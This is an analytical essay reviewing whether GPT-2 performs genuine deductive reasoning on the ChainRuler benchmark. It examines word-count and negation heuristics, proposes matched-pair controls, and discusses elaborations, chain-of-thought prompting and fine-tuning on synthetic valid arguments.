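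There is good evidence for both tendencies in GPT-3, OpenAI's closely related successor to GPT-2. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version a few solved examples followed by a new question. After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a test of factual knowledge with four solved examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only 24.7% should have. It overused the answer from the last example about twice as much as the answer from the first (16.1% against 8.5%).

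These were labels attached to solved examples, and the words in a ChainRuler rule play a different role. Zhao and colleagues also ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but only to show that its accuracy varied with the prompt and improved when they corrected for its biases. They did not measure the effects of frequency and recency separately in that model.

### Words that are likely anyway

Language models give some answers more probability than others regardless of the problem. On a set of texts divided evenly among fourteen topics, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) partly explains such differences. A language model spreads its probability over every possible wording, so an option can score low because a synonym is more probable. Even if GPT-2 concluded that Jill was guilty,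 any probability it gave to "at fault" would lower the raw score for "guilty".

A fixed preference of this kind can't explain why GPT-2's accuracy varies with the distractors, since ChainRuler draws those independently of the answer words. It could still shift the scores for a whole class of problems, or hide a small contribution from inference. Holtzman and colleagues correct for it by dividing:

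corrected score = p(answer | problem) / p(answer | a short neutral text).

This score improved accuracy on most of their multiple-choice datasets, for both GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it can also lower accuracy. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) tested Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, on picking a syllogism's conclusion from all the possible ones, and reports much lower accuracy with this score than with raw probabilities. A careful test would report results with both scoring methods.

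For ChainRuler, it would be more useful to divide each answer's probability by its probability when all of Jill's rules are kept but the fact is changed to "Jill is N/A". This follows Zhao and colleagues, who estimate a model's bias by replacing the informative part of the input with "N/A". The rules and their word counts are the same in both versions, so their effect should largely cancel, along with any preference for particular words. The ratio should then mostly reflect the effect of learning that Jill is green.

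The length of the options matters too, because Betz and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the words, and "not generous" has one more word than "generous". Suppose that after "Lily is", GPT-2 gives "generous" a probability of 0.1 and "not" a probability of 0.2, and that after "not" it gives "generous" 0.3. The negated answer then scores 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06, which is lower than 0.1. Averaging the log-probabilities over the words instead, as many researchers do, would give it the equivalent of 0.24, which is higher. Multiplying therefore works against negated answers, so length can't be the reason GPT-2 would choose "not generous" for Lily. The extra word could lower accuracy on problems like Bill's, where the right answer contains it.

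### Trouble with "not"

Contraposed problems contain more negations than ordinary ones, so GPT-2 might fail on them because it handles "not" badly, regardless of how well it applies rules. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found this weakness in BERT and two other models of the time. BERT completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly". They also tested the effect of putting a single misleading word before a sentence. Given "Talk? Birds can ...", BERT answered "talk". The most misleading words were those BERT already rated as plausible. On most of the test sets, they made it miss more than half the questions it had previously got right. Much of this effect remained when twenty neutral sentences separated the word from the question. Random words caused far fewer errors, so BERT was not simply repeating whatever it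 had just read.

In one task, *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-2 could choose between "not" and "really" in sentences such as "It was ... a fracture, it was really a break." The four sizes of GPT-2 scored 53%, 53%, 59% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that GPT-Neo and OPT, two later families of similar models, also tend to repeat earlier words whether or not the new sentence is negated.

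GPT-2 does react to "not", though. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) compared the probability that the smallest GPT-2 gives to a word after an affirmative sentence opening and after its negation. They count it as a failure if the word is more probable after the affirmative opening, and the model failed on every sentence about capital cities. But if the affirmative sentence is true, a model that understood "not" should do the same. "Paris" should be less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is". On average, negation made the word nearly eight times less probable, which suggests that the model is sensitive to "not".

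If negation is the main obstacle, ChainRuler problems whose fact contains no "not" should be easier. Betz and colleagues found that GPT-2's direct answers to these problems were 1.2 percentage points more accurate than average when the problems didn't involve contraposition and 2.7 points less accurate when they did. Negation in the fact therefore made little difference, although the problems' rules and options can still contain "not".

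The control could remove "not" and all other negations from the problems, using only "guilty" and "innocent" in the distractors and options. If GPT-2 still followed the word counts, its trouble with "not" would not be the reason. Contraposition needs a separate comparison with problems that contain just as many negations but require only forward steps, such as applying "If someone is not green, then they are not loud" to someone who is not green.

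All the ChainRuler results also come from a single model size. Testing smaller versions of GPT-2 would show whether the model relies less on word counts as it grows. Lialin and colleagues found no clear improvement with size across their tasks, and the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 usually matched or beat the one twice as large.

### Could the test hide an ability?

A child who understands a concept may still fail a test of it, because the test also requires remembering instructions or holding back a tempting reply. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that task demands also affect language models, especially small ones. GPT-2 is a small model, so its failure on ChainRuler might be due more to the test's task demands than to an inability to reason.

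They compared a demanding and a less demanding way of testing the same ability in four domains:

| Domain | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the probability of the word |
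| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Answer a question about which is correct | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

Thirteen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters took these tests. They generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The relation between the gap and model size was statistically significant in every domain except the puzzles, and it was weak in Pythia, one of the five model families. A similar gap appeared within a single model during training, with its abilities showing up earlier on the less demanding tests. Hu and Frank left GPT-2 out because they wanted models that performed reasonably well, so applying their result to GPT-2 is an extrapolation.

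The objection is much weaker here because ChainRuler already uses the less demanding method of comparing the probabilities of given answers. A confusing format also wouldn't by itself explain why accuracy ranges from very high to below chance depending on the distractors.

That pattern could come from the difficulty of "inhibiting a response", which Hu and Frank list among the things that make tests hard for children. GPT-2 might work out that Lily is generous and still choose "not generous" because the repeated phrase has a stronger effect on its output. Comparing probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. On puzzles of this kind, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer even when they only had to compare the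 two.

Even if repeated words usually outweigh any deductive inference GPT-2 makes, the inference should still decide some close cases, so replacing the rules' if-parts should lower accuracy. Betz and colleagues replaced them, and accuracy did not drop. That makes a substantial hidden ability to reason deductively unlikely, though it doesn't exclude a small one. A better test would measure the effect of the rules even when it is too weak to change the answer.

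### A test with matched counts

Such a test can use pairs of problems that contain the same words equally often but have different answers. Here is one version of a problem about Jill:

- Jill is green. If someone is **green**, then they are loud. If someone is **empty**, then they are tall. If someone is loud, then they are guilty. If someone is tall, then they are innocent.

In the other version, "green" and "empty" change places:

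- Jill is green. If someone is **empty**, then they are loud. If someone is **green**, then they are tall. If someone is loud, then they are guilty. If someone is tall, then they are innocent.

Jill is guilty in the first version and innocent in the second. The only answer options are "guilty" and "innocent", since "not guilty" would also be true in the second. Both versions have the same then-parts in the same order. A program that counts then-parts or mentions, or is biased toward recent words or the word "guilty", must give the same answer to both versions, and so gets exactly one right.

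It makes sense to score such problems in pairs. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with much newer models, using two wordings of the same problem about the order of people in a line. GPT-5-mini was about equally accurate with each wording (70% and 72%), but it got both right in only 55% of the pairs and exactly one right in 33%. The same scoring works equally well for Jill's pair, even though its two problems use the same words and have different answers.

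Adding the same distractor to both versions, for instance "If someone is lonely, then they are guilty," can measure how strongly a model follows the counts. The count is then two to one for "guilty", which is the right answer in the first version and the wrong one in the second. In half of the pairs, the extra rule should end in "innocent" instead, so that a general preference for one word cancels out.

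Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, offer a suitable measure, the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

They used it for the word-overlap heuristic that McCoy and colleagues had found in BERT. After one pass through the training data, the smaller BERT scored 97.3% on examples where the heuristic gave the right answer and 3.6% on examples where it gave the wrong one. The difference between these scores is a HEUR of 93.7. After six passes, HEUR had fallen to 18.5, while accuracy on the ordinary test had risen only from 83.8% to 84.5%.

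A low HEUR is not enough, however. BERT's two scores after six passes were 62.0% and 43.5%, which average only 53% where guessing gives 50%. It had largely stopped following the heuristic without learning to solve the problems. Combining HEUR with the share of pairs in which both answers are right avoids this confusion. With the extra distractor, three programs would score as follows on Jill's problems:

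| Program | Count favours the right answer | Count favours the wrong answer | HEUR | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| Applies the rules | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The pairs can also reveal an inference too weak to change the answer. Call the two versions A and B, and compare how strongly GPT-2 prefers "guilty" in each:

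effect of the rules = log [p(guilty | A) / p(guilty | B)] − log [p(innocent | A) / p(innocent | B)].

If "guilty" is three times as probable as "innocent" in A and twice as probable in B, GPT-2 chooses "guilty" both times and gets B wrong. But the effect is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41, so exchanging the if-parts moved GPT-2's probabilities in the right direction. An average effect close to zero over many pairs would be much stronger evidence against hidden inference than unchanged accuracy is.

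A program could still solve these pairs while ignoring which part of each rule came first. It could start from "green", find another word in the same sentence, and continue from there until it reached an answer. Another pair can rule this out by keeping the last two rules and reversing the others. In one version, green people are loud and tall people are green. In the other, loud people are green and green people are tall. "Green" is linked to both "loud" and "tall" each time, but Jill is guilty in the first version and innocent in the second. Only a program that distinguishes "if" from "then" can get both right.

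## What changes when GPT-2 writes before it answers

In the results discussed so far, GPT-2 answered from the problem alone. In the other half of their study, Betz and colleagues first had it write a few sentences about each problem, called an elaboration. They added the elaboration to the problem and then used the same model to score the three options as before.

People often solve problems better when they think aloud, and Betz and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could benefit too. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) had already tried a similar method on common-sense questions in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*. They had GPT-2 and similar models write questions about a problem, such as what the purpose of an internship is, and answer them. A model then used these answers to choose an option. Text from the largest GPT-2 raised accuracy by an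 average of 7.75 percentage points on a task about causes and effects, but lowered it by 3.65 points on a general-knowledge task.

Text that contained no reasoning also improved accuracy on the cause-and-effect task. Fragments of up to five words from a Google collection of common phrases raised it by 7.5 points. When Shwartz and colleagues asked online workers to judge texts that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the workers found many of them unhelpful or even false.

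### Six kinds of elaboration

Betz and colleagues tried six ways of getting GPT-2 to write about a problem. In three of them, called "few-shot", the prompt begins with two solved examples.

| Kind | Prompt | What GPT-2 wrote about Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The problem and the three options, then "Explain!" | A question about the difference between innocent and guilty, then "If you are guilty, you are not innocent." |
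| Few-shot, conclusions | The same, after examples that list the fact and each conclusion in turn | "Jill is green. It follows that Jill is innocent. Therefore, Jill is innocent." |
| Few-shot, proof chain | The same, after examples that list the fact, the needed rules in order and the final conclusion | "Jill is green", the two needed rules in order, "Therefore, Jill is guilty." |
| Few-shot, both | The same, after examples that alternate rules and conclusions | "Jill is green", the first needed rule, "It follows that Jill is loud", then "If someone is loud, then they are innocent. Therefore, Jill is innocent." |
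| Structured | The problem and "Therefore, Jill", continued four separate times | "Jill is guilty", repeated |
| Recursive | The same, but each new sentence joins the problem before GPT-2 writes the next | "Jill is guilty", repeated |

The two solved examples are the problems about Bill and Chris. Bill's problem contains the rule "If someone is lonely, then they are not brown", but the rule appears in the proof-chain solution as "If someone is brown, then they are not lonely". The example therefore gave GPT-2 the contrapositive with no explanation of the change.

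For comparison, Betz and colleagues built four texts directly from the test data:

- one of the three options, chosen at random and repeated four times
- four random statements from the problem
- the intermediate conclusions, which for Jill would be "Jill is loud"
- the right answer, repeated four times

They call the last two "oracles", because writing them requires having solved at least part of the problem.

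### Gains and losses

Elaborations helped most where GPT-2's direct answers had been worst. They raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points where it had been below one third, for instance at an effective distraction above 3. They raised it by up to 6 points on problems without contraposition and with an effective distraction of 2, where GPT-2 had already done fairly well. They lowered accuracy where it had been high and the distractors had favoured the right answer.

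These gains come from the best of the six kinds of elaboration in each group of problems, so picking one kind in advance would have produced smaller gains. On problems without contraposition, recursive elaborations were mostly the best, except when there were very long chains and many misleading distractors, where few-shot elaborations did better. On problems with contraposition, the best kind varied widely. Solved examples did not raise accuracy much overall. Elaborations that imitated a proof chain beat direct answers only on problems whose fact contained no "not".

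Part of this pattern could arise even if the added text were useless. Suppose GPT-2 gets 20% of some group of problems right, and we add a randomly chosen option, repeated four times. If GPT-2 always picks the added option, it will be right one time in three, a gain of 13 points. In a group where it had been right 90% of the time, the same change would lower its accuracy by 57 points. Adding random options therefore moves accuracy towards one third.

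For this reason the gain of 6 points is better evidence than the gain of 9. Noise can't improve a score already well above one third, so either the elaborations must have contained something useful there, or the prompt that produced them must have suited GPT-2 better than the prompt for direct answers. An easy control would be to score the direct answers after the words "Therefore, we may conclude that", which introduce the structured and recursive elaborations, without letting GPT-2 write anything first.

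### The most faithful elaborations

Much larger gains came from a small group of elaborations that Betz and colleagues describe as the most faithful to the problem. They measured faithfulness with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **u** is the embedding of the elaboration and **v** that of the problem, then

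faithfulness = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. On problems without contraposition, the most faithful 7% of recursive elaborations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with no elaboration. For structured elaborations the figure was 16 points.

An elaboration that is faithful in this sense resembles the problem but doesn't necessarily follow from it. For example, "Jill is innocent" is false, but its name and predicate both appear in Jill's problem, so it would probably score about as high as "Jill is guilty".

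On problems with contraposition, faithfulness was unrelated to accuracy. Betz and colleagues checked these cases by hand and concluded that faithful elaborations did help there too, but that the embeddings failed to capture implication. They give no figures for this check. If the embeddings don't capture implication in problems with contraposition, they may not capture it in the other problems either.

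Shared vocabulary would explain both results. In problems without contraposition, the predicate of the right answer always occurs in the problem, at the end of the chain, so an elaboration that reuses the problem's words has a fair chance of containing the right answer. In a contraposed problem like Lily's, "generous" occurs only after "not", so reusing the problem's words is as likely to produce "Lily is not generous" as the right answer, "Lily is generous".

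Faithfulness also leaves most of the variation in GPT-2's accuracy unexplained. In a statistical model of which problems GPT-2 got right, depth and effective distraction explained 2.7% of the variation. Adding faithfulness, similarity to the question and similarity to the right answer raised this to 9.8%. Some of that increase was inevitable, since an elaboration that resembles the right answer usually makes GPT-2 more likely to choose it.

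### Better reasoning or better words to count

The elaboration might lead GPT-2 to stop counting words and use a better method, or it might just give GPT-2 better words to count. To test this, Betz and colleagues again plotted the right answer's score against total luck, which now included the right predicate's occurrences in the elaboration. If GPT-2 had stopped counting, the line should have flattened.

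The score still rose with total luck, slightly more steeply for structured and recursive elaborations than for the others. Elaborations also raised total luck by an average of 0.35 to 0.7 occurrences per problem. Betz and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 uses the same heuristic with and without elaborations, and that elaborations make the heuristic succeed more often.

When GPT-2 answered directly, each additional occurrence of the right predicate raised that predicate's score by about .09. An extra 0.35 to 0.7 occurrences should therefore raise it by about .03 to .06, roughly the size of the modest gains in accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the score compares two options and accuracy compares three.

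But total luck is an incomplete measure because it ignores the wrong answers. On a problem like Jill's, repeating a random option four times would raise total luck by 4/3 on average, more than the real elaborations did, without helping the model find the answer. For a model that counts, a better measure is how many more mentions the right answer gains than the wrong ones.

The oracles provide more direct evidence because the experimenters chose the text. Repeating the right answer four times raised accuracy above 80%, so mentioning an answer does make GPT-2 more likely to choose it. The other oracle supplied correct intermediate steps, such as "Jill is loud". With that sentence added, only one use of modus ponens remains, so a solver that could apply even one rule should find the problem much easier. The sentence should not help a model that counts words, because it mentions none of the options.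 On most problems without contraposition, GPT-2 did better with its own recursive elaborations, many of them a single repeated sentence, than with these correct intermediate steps. That is hard to explain unless the final choice depends mainly on which answer is mentioned in the text.

### Is there reasoning in the text?

Betz and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "all in the context generation" and that the final prediction remains "stupid". The evidence is good for the second claim but much weaker for the first.

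GPT-2 uses next-word probabilities both to write an elaboration and to score an answer. When it continues "Therefore, Jill is" with "guilty", it relies on the probability of "guilty" given the problem and a few more words, which is nearly the same quantity it uses in a direct answer. If word counts determine that probability in a direct answer, inference probably doesn't determine it in an elaboration. The word "therefore" might make some difference, since it often introduces a conclusion on web pages.

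Betz and colleagues report the experiment with replaced if-parts only for direct answers. Having GPT-2 write elaborations for those problems, whose rules no longer connect, could settle whether inference contributes to the elaborations. If they named the original right answer as often as elaborations for the intact problems do, inference would have contributed nothing to them.

About half of the recursive elaborations were one sentence repeated four times. In these cases, writing cannot have helped GPT-2 work through the problem, because it wrote the first sentence from the problem alone, just as it gave its direct answers, and then added nothing new. The elaboration about Jill goes straight to "Jill is guilty" without mentioning that she is loud. The three repetitions then add to the count of "guilty", but they would have added to the count of "innocent" if GPT-2 had written that first.

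Betz and colleagues also regard this repetition as a sign of poor inference. They found that recursive elaborations helped more when they were less repetitive, and suggest that in those cases GPT-2 did work out what else followed from its first sentence. That may sometimes be true, but an elaboration can also vary by contradicting itself. The recursive elaboration about Lily says twice that she is in need of money and then twice that she is not.

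For structured elaborations, by contrast, more repetition went with higher accuracy. GPT-2 wrote the four sentences of each elaboration independently, so the elaboration is in effect a vote among four samples. If the sentences match, GPT-2 must have given that sentence a high probability each time.

The few-shot elaborations contain better examples of inference. Given solved examples that alternate rules and conclusions, GPT-2 wrote that Lily is blue, that blue people are careful, so Lily is careful, and that careful people are loud, so Lily is loud. Both conclusions follow by modus ponens, and neither appears in the problem. GPT-2 stopped just before the contraposed rule. Because the elaboration never mentions "generous", this mostly correct proof would not help a model that chooses its answer by counting words.

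The same kind of prompt produced a worse result for Jill. GPT-2 correctly derived "Jill is loud", but then replaced the conclusion of the next rule it needed with the distractor's, so that loud people became innocent instead of guilty. The proof chain about Jill had no errors, while the one about Lily contained invented rules, for instance that people in need of money are not careful, and reached the wrong answer.

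Two examples can't show how often GPT-2 got its steps right. Betz and colleagues measured how many words and pairs of neighbouring words GPT-2's elaborations shared with ideal ones. Elaborations that imitated proof chains were very similar to the ideal chains, but among them, greater similarity no longer went with higher accuracy. This makes sense, because writing "innocent" instead of "guilty" ruins a proof but changes hardly any of its words. When the solved examples listed only conclusions, GPT-2 mostly failed to write the correct ones.

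So GPT-2 could imitate the form of a proof and sometimes took a valid step, but fairly simple copying might be enough to do this. After "Lily is blue. If someone is", it could repeat "blue" and then copy the words that followed "blue" in the rule. This copying goes from the if-part to the then-part, as modus ponens requires, and is more than counting words. It would fail on a contraposed rule, where the solver has to work from the then-part back to the if-part.

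Even much larger models can follow superficial cues when they write out their steps. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, gave four models arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. If the question was about Judy's apples, the extra sentence might be about Judy's mother. On problems from a standard collection, Google's PaLM 2 used an ordinary irrelevant sentence in its steps 18.4% of the time, but one that shared a name with the question 57.9% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 21.1% and 35.5%. In longer problems, the models tended to follow such cues more in the early steps and less as they approached the answer.

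Newer models seem to do some of the work as they write. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested an earlier finding of this kind on small arithmetic problems. It found no evidence that the intermediate value existed before the model wrote the steps, though one of its tests was inconclusive.

### The link to chain of thought

Having a language model write before it answers became standard practice soon after the 2021 study, but people were already getting GPT-3 to write out its steps in July 2020. Examples are listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website. The method became widely known through Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put solved examples with written steps into the prompt, much as the few-shot elaborations do. This more than doubled the accuracy of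 the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on a set of school mathematics problems.

In a May 2022 postscript on their project page, Betz and colleagues wrote that PaLM had exactly the skill they had tested for in GPT-2, the ability to write sensible steps and use them to improve its answers. PaLM's largest version has 540 billion parameters, 360 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Wei and colleagues found that writing steps first helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" steps and did worse than without them. Many of GPT-2's elaborations were also fluent but illogical.

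Wei and colleagues ran two controls that bear on whether the content of the text matters. In one, models wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave them extra computation but no steps. In the other, models wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than answering directly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had reached the right answer, and found the steps correct in all but two. They left open whether the network was "reasoning".

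A second postscript, from June 2022, points to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which showed that the method also works without solved examples. Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the question, let the model write, and then gave it back its own text with a request for the answer. On a set of arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a large version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The procedure is similar to the free elaboration that Betz and colleagues used in 2021, although Kojima and colleagues don't cite them and name self-talk as a forerunner.

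Kojima and colleagues also tried the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on these problems. It got 3.2% right without the added sentence and 2.2% with it. In the sample they print, about a boy called Todd who eats 32 cupcakes, GPT-2 wrote that Todd's brother eats 32 cupcakes and repeated this until it ran out of space, much like the recursive elaborations. Such repetition can help in ChainRuler, because the repeated sentence may happen to be one of the three options, but here GPT-2 had to calculate the answer, so repeating one fact from the problem didn't help.

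## Fine-tuning GPT-2 on valid arguments

In the ChainRuler study, Betz and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on texts chosen for a purpose. The same three researchers had already fine-tuned smaller versions of GPT-2 on simpler arguments in *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (Betz, Voigt and Richardson, 2020). They reasoned that people often argue badly, so human writing contains too few good inferences for a model to learn from. Students learn critical thinking by doing many well-chosen exercises, and GPT-2 might learn it the same way.

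### The arguments and the tests

Betz and colleagues started from eight simple schemes, or forms of valid argument, including modus ponens, modus tollens, contraposition and the chain rule. They varied these by adding negations, using compound predicates such as "F or G", and applying De Morgan's laws, which for instance turn "not (F or G)" into "not F and not G". This gave 71 schemes in all.

A program then wrote the arguments in English by picking a phrasing for each sentence, filling in predicates from a domain such as family relations, football clubs or shampoo brands, and shuffling the premises. Two domains, dinosaurs and philosophers, appeared only in the tests. So did some phrasings, including "If someone is an F, then they are a G", which ChainRuler later used.

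They fine-tuned the three smaller sizes of GPT-2 (117M, 345M and 762M parameters) but not the largest, which was later tested on ChainRuler. One training set had arguments from only three core schemes: modus ponens, contraposition and the chain rule. Another covered the eight base schemes, and the largest covered all 71. Half of each training set was ordinary text from news stories and books.

To test a model, they gave it an argument with the end of the conclusion missing and let it write the rest. In one example, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James, and every classmate of James is not a classmate of Theodore. It follows that every workmate of Brad is not a classmate of Theodore. There were three ways of scoring this:

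- In the split task, the text stops after "is not a", and the model has to write "classmate of Theodore".
- In the extended task, the text stops after "is", and the model has to write "not a classmate of Theodore".
- The inverted task uses the same text as the extended one but counts how often the model writes the opposite, "a classmate of Theodore". Here a low score is good.

These are the results for the 762M model:

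| Task | Untrained | New schemes, familiar domains | New schemes, new domains | Trained schemes, familiar domains | Trained schemes, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 21.4% | 85.4% | 69.4% | 99.9% | 89.0% |
| Extended | 10.7% | 60.3% | 45.8% | 99.9% | 76.2% |
| Inverted (errors) | 1.5% | 16.9% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The model could write anything, so the untrained scores can't be compared with ChainRuler's one-in-three chance level. The columns for new schemes matter most because they show how well a model trained on three or eight schemes does on the others. In familiar domains, the trained model's accuracy on the split task was about four times the untrained model's. When Betz and colleagues rewrote the premises of 100 arguments by hand, accuracy on new schemes hardly changed (82.0% and 59.3%), so the model did not depend on the exact sentence patterns.

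Errors in the inverted task also increased. When the fine-tuned model named the right predicate in the extended task, it got the "not" right 78% of the time in familiar domains and 67% of the time in new ones. Training on a few schemes evidently taught it which predicate to name much better than whether to negate it.

Betz and colleagues also had each model complete, 100 times, an argument unlike any in the corpus: every philosopher is mortal, Hermes is not mortal, therefore Hermes ... The correct conclusion, by modus tollens, is that Hermes is not a philosopher. The 762M model trained on only the three core schemes, which don't include modus tollens, was right every time. Without that training, the 762M model was right twice. In 12 completions it wrote that Hermes "is immortal", which only repeats a premise, and in 8 it wrote that he "is mortal", which contradicts one. The 117M model trained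 on the same three schemes was also right only twice, and its completions tended to drift to unrelated topics, including football clubs and shampoo.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. Accuracy on a diagnostic set for natural language inference rose by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model's size. Two harder tests, one on finding an argument's missing premise and one using civil-service exam questions, showed no effect.

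### Could the model be pairing words?

Betz and colleagues conclude that the models generalize the core schemes correctly. The Hermes result looks like modus tollens, and it can't come from counting mentions, because "mortal" occurs twice in the premises and "philosopher" only once, so a program that picks the most frequent predicate gets it wrong. Fine-tuning evidently overcame any tendency to count mentions, but the models could have learned a different word-level strategy instead.

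In short arguments like these, the conclusion usually needs the predicate that has appeared only once so far. The premises of the Hermes argument contain "mortal" twice and "philosopher" once, so the conclusion needs "philosopher." A program following this unused-predicate strategy would choose that word by counting, without using the meaning of "every" or the order of the parts of a rule.

The strategy works for modus tollens and for all three core schemes, because each predicate occurs exactly twice in the finished argument. The number of "not"s in the finished argument is also even. A program could therefore decide whether to write "not" by checking whether the number so far is odd:

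| Scheme | Text so far | Predicate used once | "Not"s so far | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Every F is a G. Ann is an F. So Ann is ... | G | 0 | a G |
| Modus tollens | Every F is a G. Ann is not a G. So Ann is ... | F | 1 | not an F |
| Chain rule | Every F is a G. Every G is an H. So every F is ... | H | 0 | an H |
| Contraposition | Every F is a G. So whoever is not a G is ... | F | 1 | not an F |

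Contraposition is the easiest case. The argument has only two predicates, and the beginning of the conclusion already contains one of them, so avoiding "whoever is not a G is not a G" is enough to pick the other. Before fine-tuning, the 762M model already completed 50% of contrapositions correctly in the split task, compared with 30% for modus ponens. Contraposition was one of the things GPT-2 handled worst in ChainRuler, so this score is easier to explain if the model was just picking the only predicate left than if it was making an inference.

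The strategy explains the extended task less well. A program can't decide whether to write "not" just by finding the leftover predicate, so the strategy alone doesn't account for the score of 60.3% on new schemes. For many schemes, the program could decide by checking whether the number of "not"s is odd, but the results on negation suggest that the model did not do this either. Even after training on all eight base schemes, it completed negated variants of modus ponens wrongly more often than correctly. One such variant is "Every F is not a G. Ann is an F. So Ann is not a G." A model that had learned modus ponens as a general rule should do almost as well on this as on the plain version, and a program that checks for an odd number of "not"s would also get it right.

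A cruder habit, copying "not" or its absence from the fact to the conclusion, fits these errors better. A model that did this would get every plain modus ponens and plain modus tollens problem right, because in both schemes the conclusion about Ann contains "not" exactly when the fact about her does. It would also get Hermes right, since "Hermes is not mortal" contains "is not". But in the negated example it would write "Ann is a G", the opposite of the right answer.

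Other results are harder to explain this way. The models trained on three schemes could also complete some arguments involving dilemmas, such as "Every F is a G or an H. Every G is a K. Every H is a K. So every F is a K." The unused-predicate strategy fails here because the premises use "K" twice. Counting consequents would succeed, because "K" ends two of the rules, but the model would need a way to choose between the two strategies. The models trained on all 71 schemes also had to get the "not"s right to earn their nearly perfect scores, but those scores are weaker evidence of a general rule because the training set contained all of those forms.

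Success on an unfamiliar form can also be partly luck. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered questions about compass directions in a phrasing it had never seen, but only because it had learned to reverse every direction. After it was trained on phrasings that required conflicting rules, it stopped reversing them all, and its accuracy on the unseen phrasing fell sharply.

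None of the tests in the 2020 study held word counts equal, as the matched pairs about Jill do. A similar pair for Hermes would be:

- Every philosopher is mortal. Every poet is famous. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes is ...
- Every poet is mortal. Every philosopher is famous. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes is ...

The first version implies that he is not a philosopher, and the second implies that he is not a poet. In both, "philosopher", "poet" and "famous" each occur once, so the unused-predicate strategy doesn't determine which conclusion is right. The same is true of ChainRuler. In Jill's problem, "guilty", "innocent" and "empty" each occur once. Good scores on the 2020 arguments are therefore no reason to expect the fine-tuned models to do well on ChainRuler. People could test this, since the smallest GPT-2 trained on all 71 schemes is available for download (Hugging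 Face, *CRiPT Model (Critical Thinking Intermediarily Pretrained Transformer)*).

### Training with distractors, gaps and longer proofs

The unused-predicate strategy works because the 2020 arguments take one step and contain no irrelevant premises. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) used arguments with multiple steps and irrelevant premises in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*. They trained T5, a transformer from Google, to write out proofs, gave it 300 examples of a new type of problem, and counted an answer as correct only if the proof was correct too.

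On problems with up to about 20 distractors, T5 scored 66.8% if its earlier training on proofs had included distractors, 56.7% if it had not, and 31.0% with no earlier training on proofs. Training on arguments without distractors therefore helped considerably on problems that had them, which is hard to explain if T5 learned only to find the leftover word. But T5 still scored ten points lower than when its earlier training had included distractors, and the 300 examples may have taught it to ignore some of the distractors.

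Training on single steps transferred less well to chains. Morishita and colleagues trained T5 on one-step arguments with critical-thinking rules like those of the 2020 corpus, then tested it on proofs of up to three steps built from more basic rules. T5 scored 63.7%, compared with 54.7% without such training and 79.1% after training on proofs of the same type as the test.

Valid arguments alone also can't teach a model when to draw no conclusion. If Hermes is mortal and every philosopher is mortal, nothing follows about whether Hermes is a philosopher, but a model using the unused-predicate strategy would conclude that he is. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) often saw a similar error in preliminary experiments for *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*. Given F and the rule "if F and G, then H", a model trained only on valid steps would conclude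 H without being given G. They therefore added distractors that lack just one necessary condition. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 42.8% on outside logic tests before any of this training, 49.9% after training without the distractors, and 52.2% after training with them.

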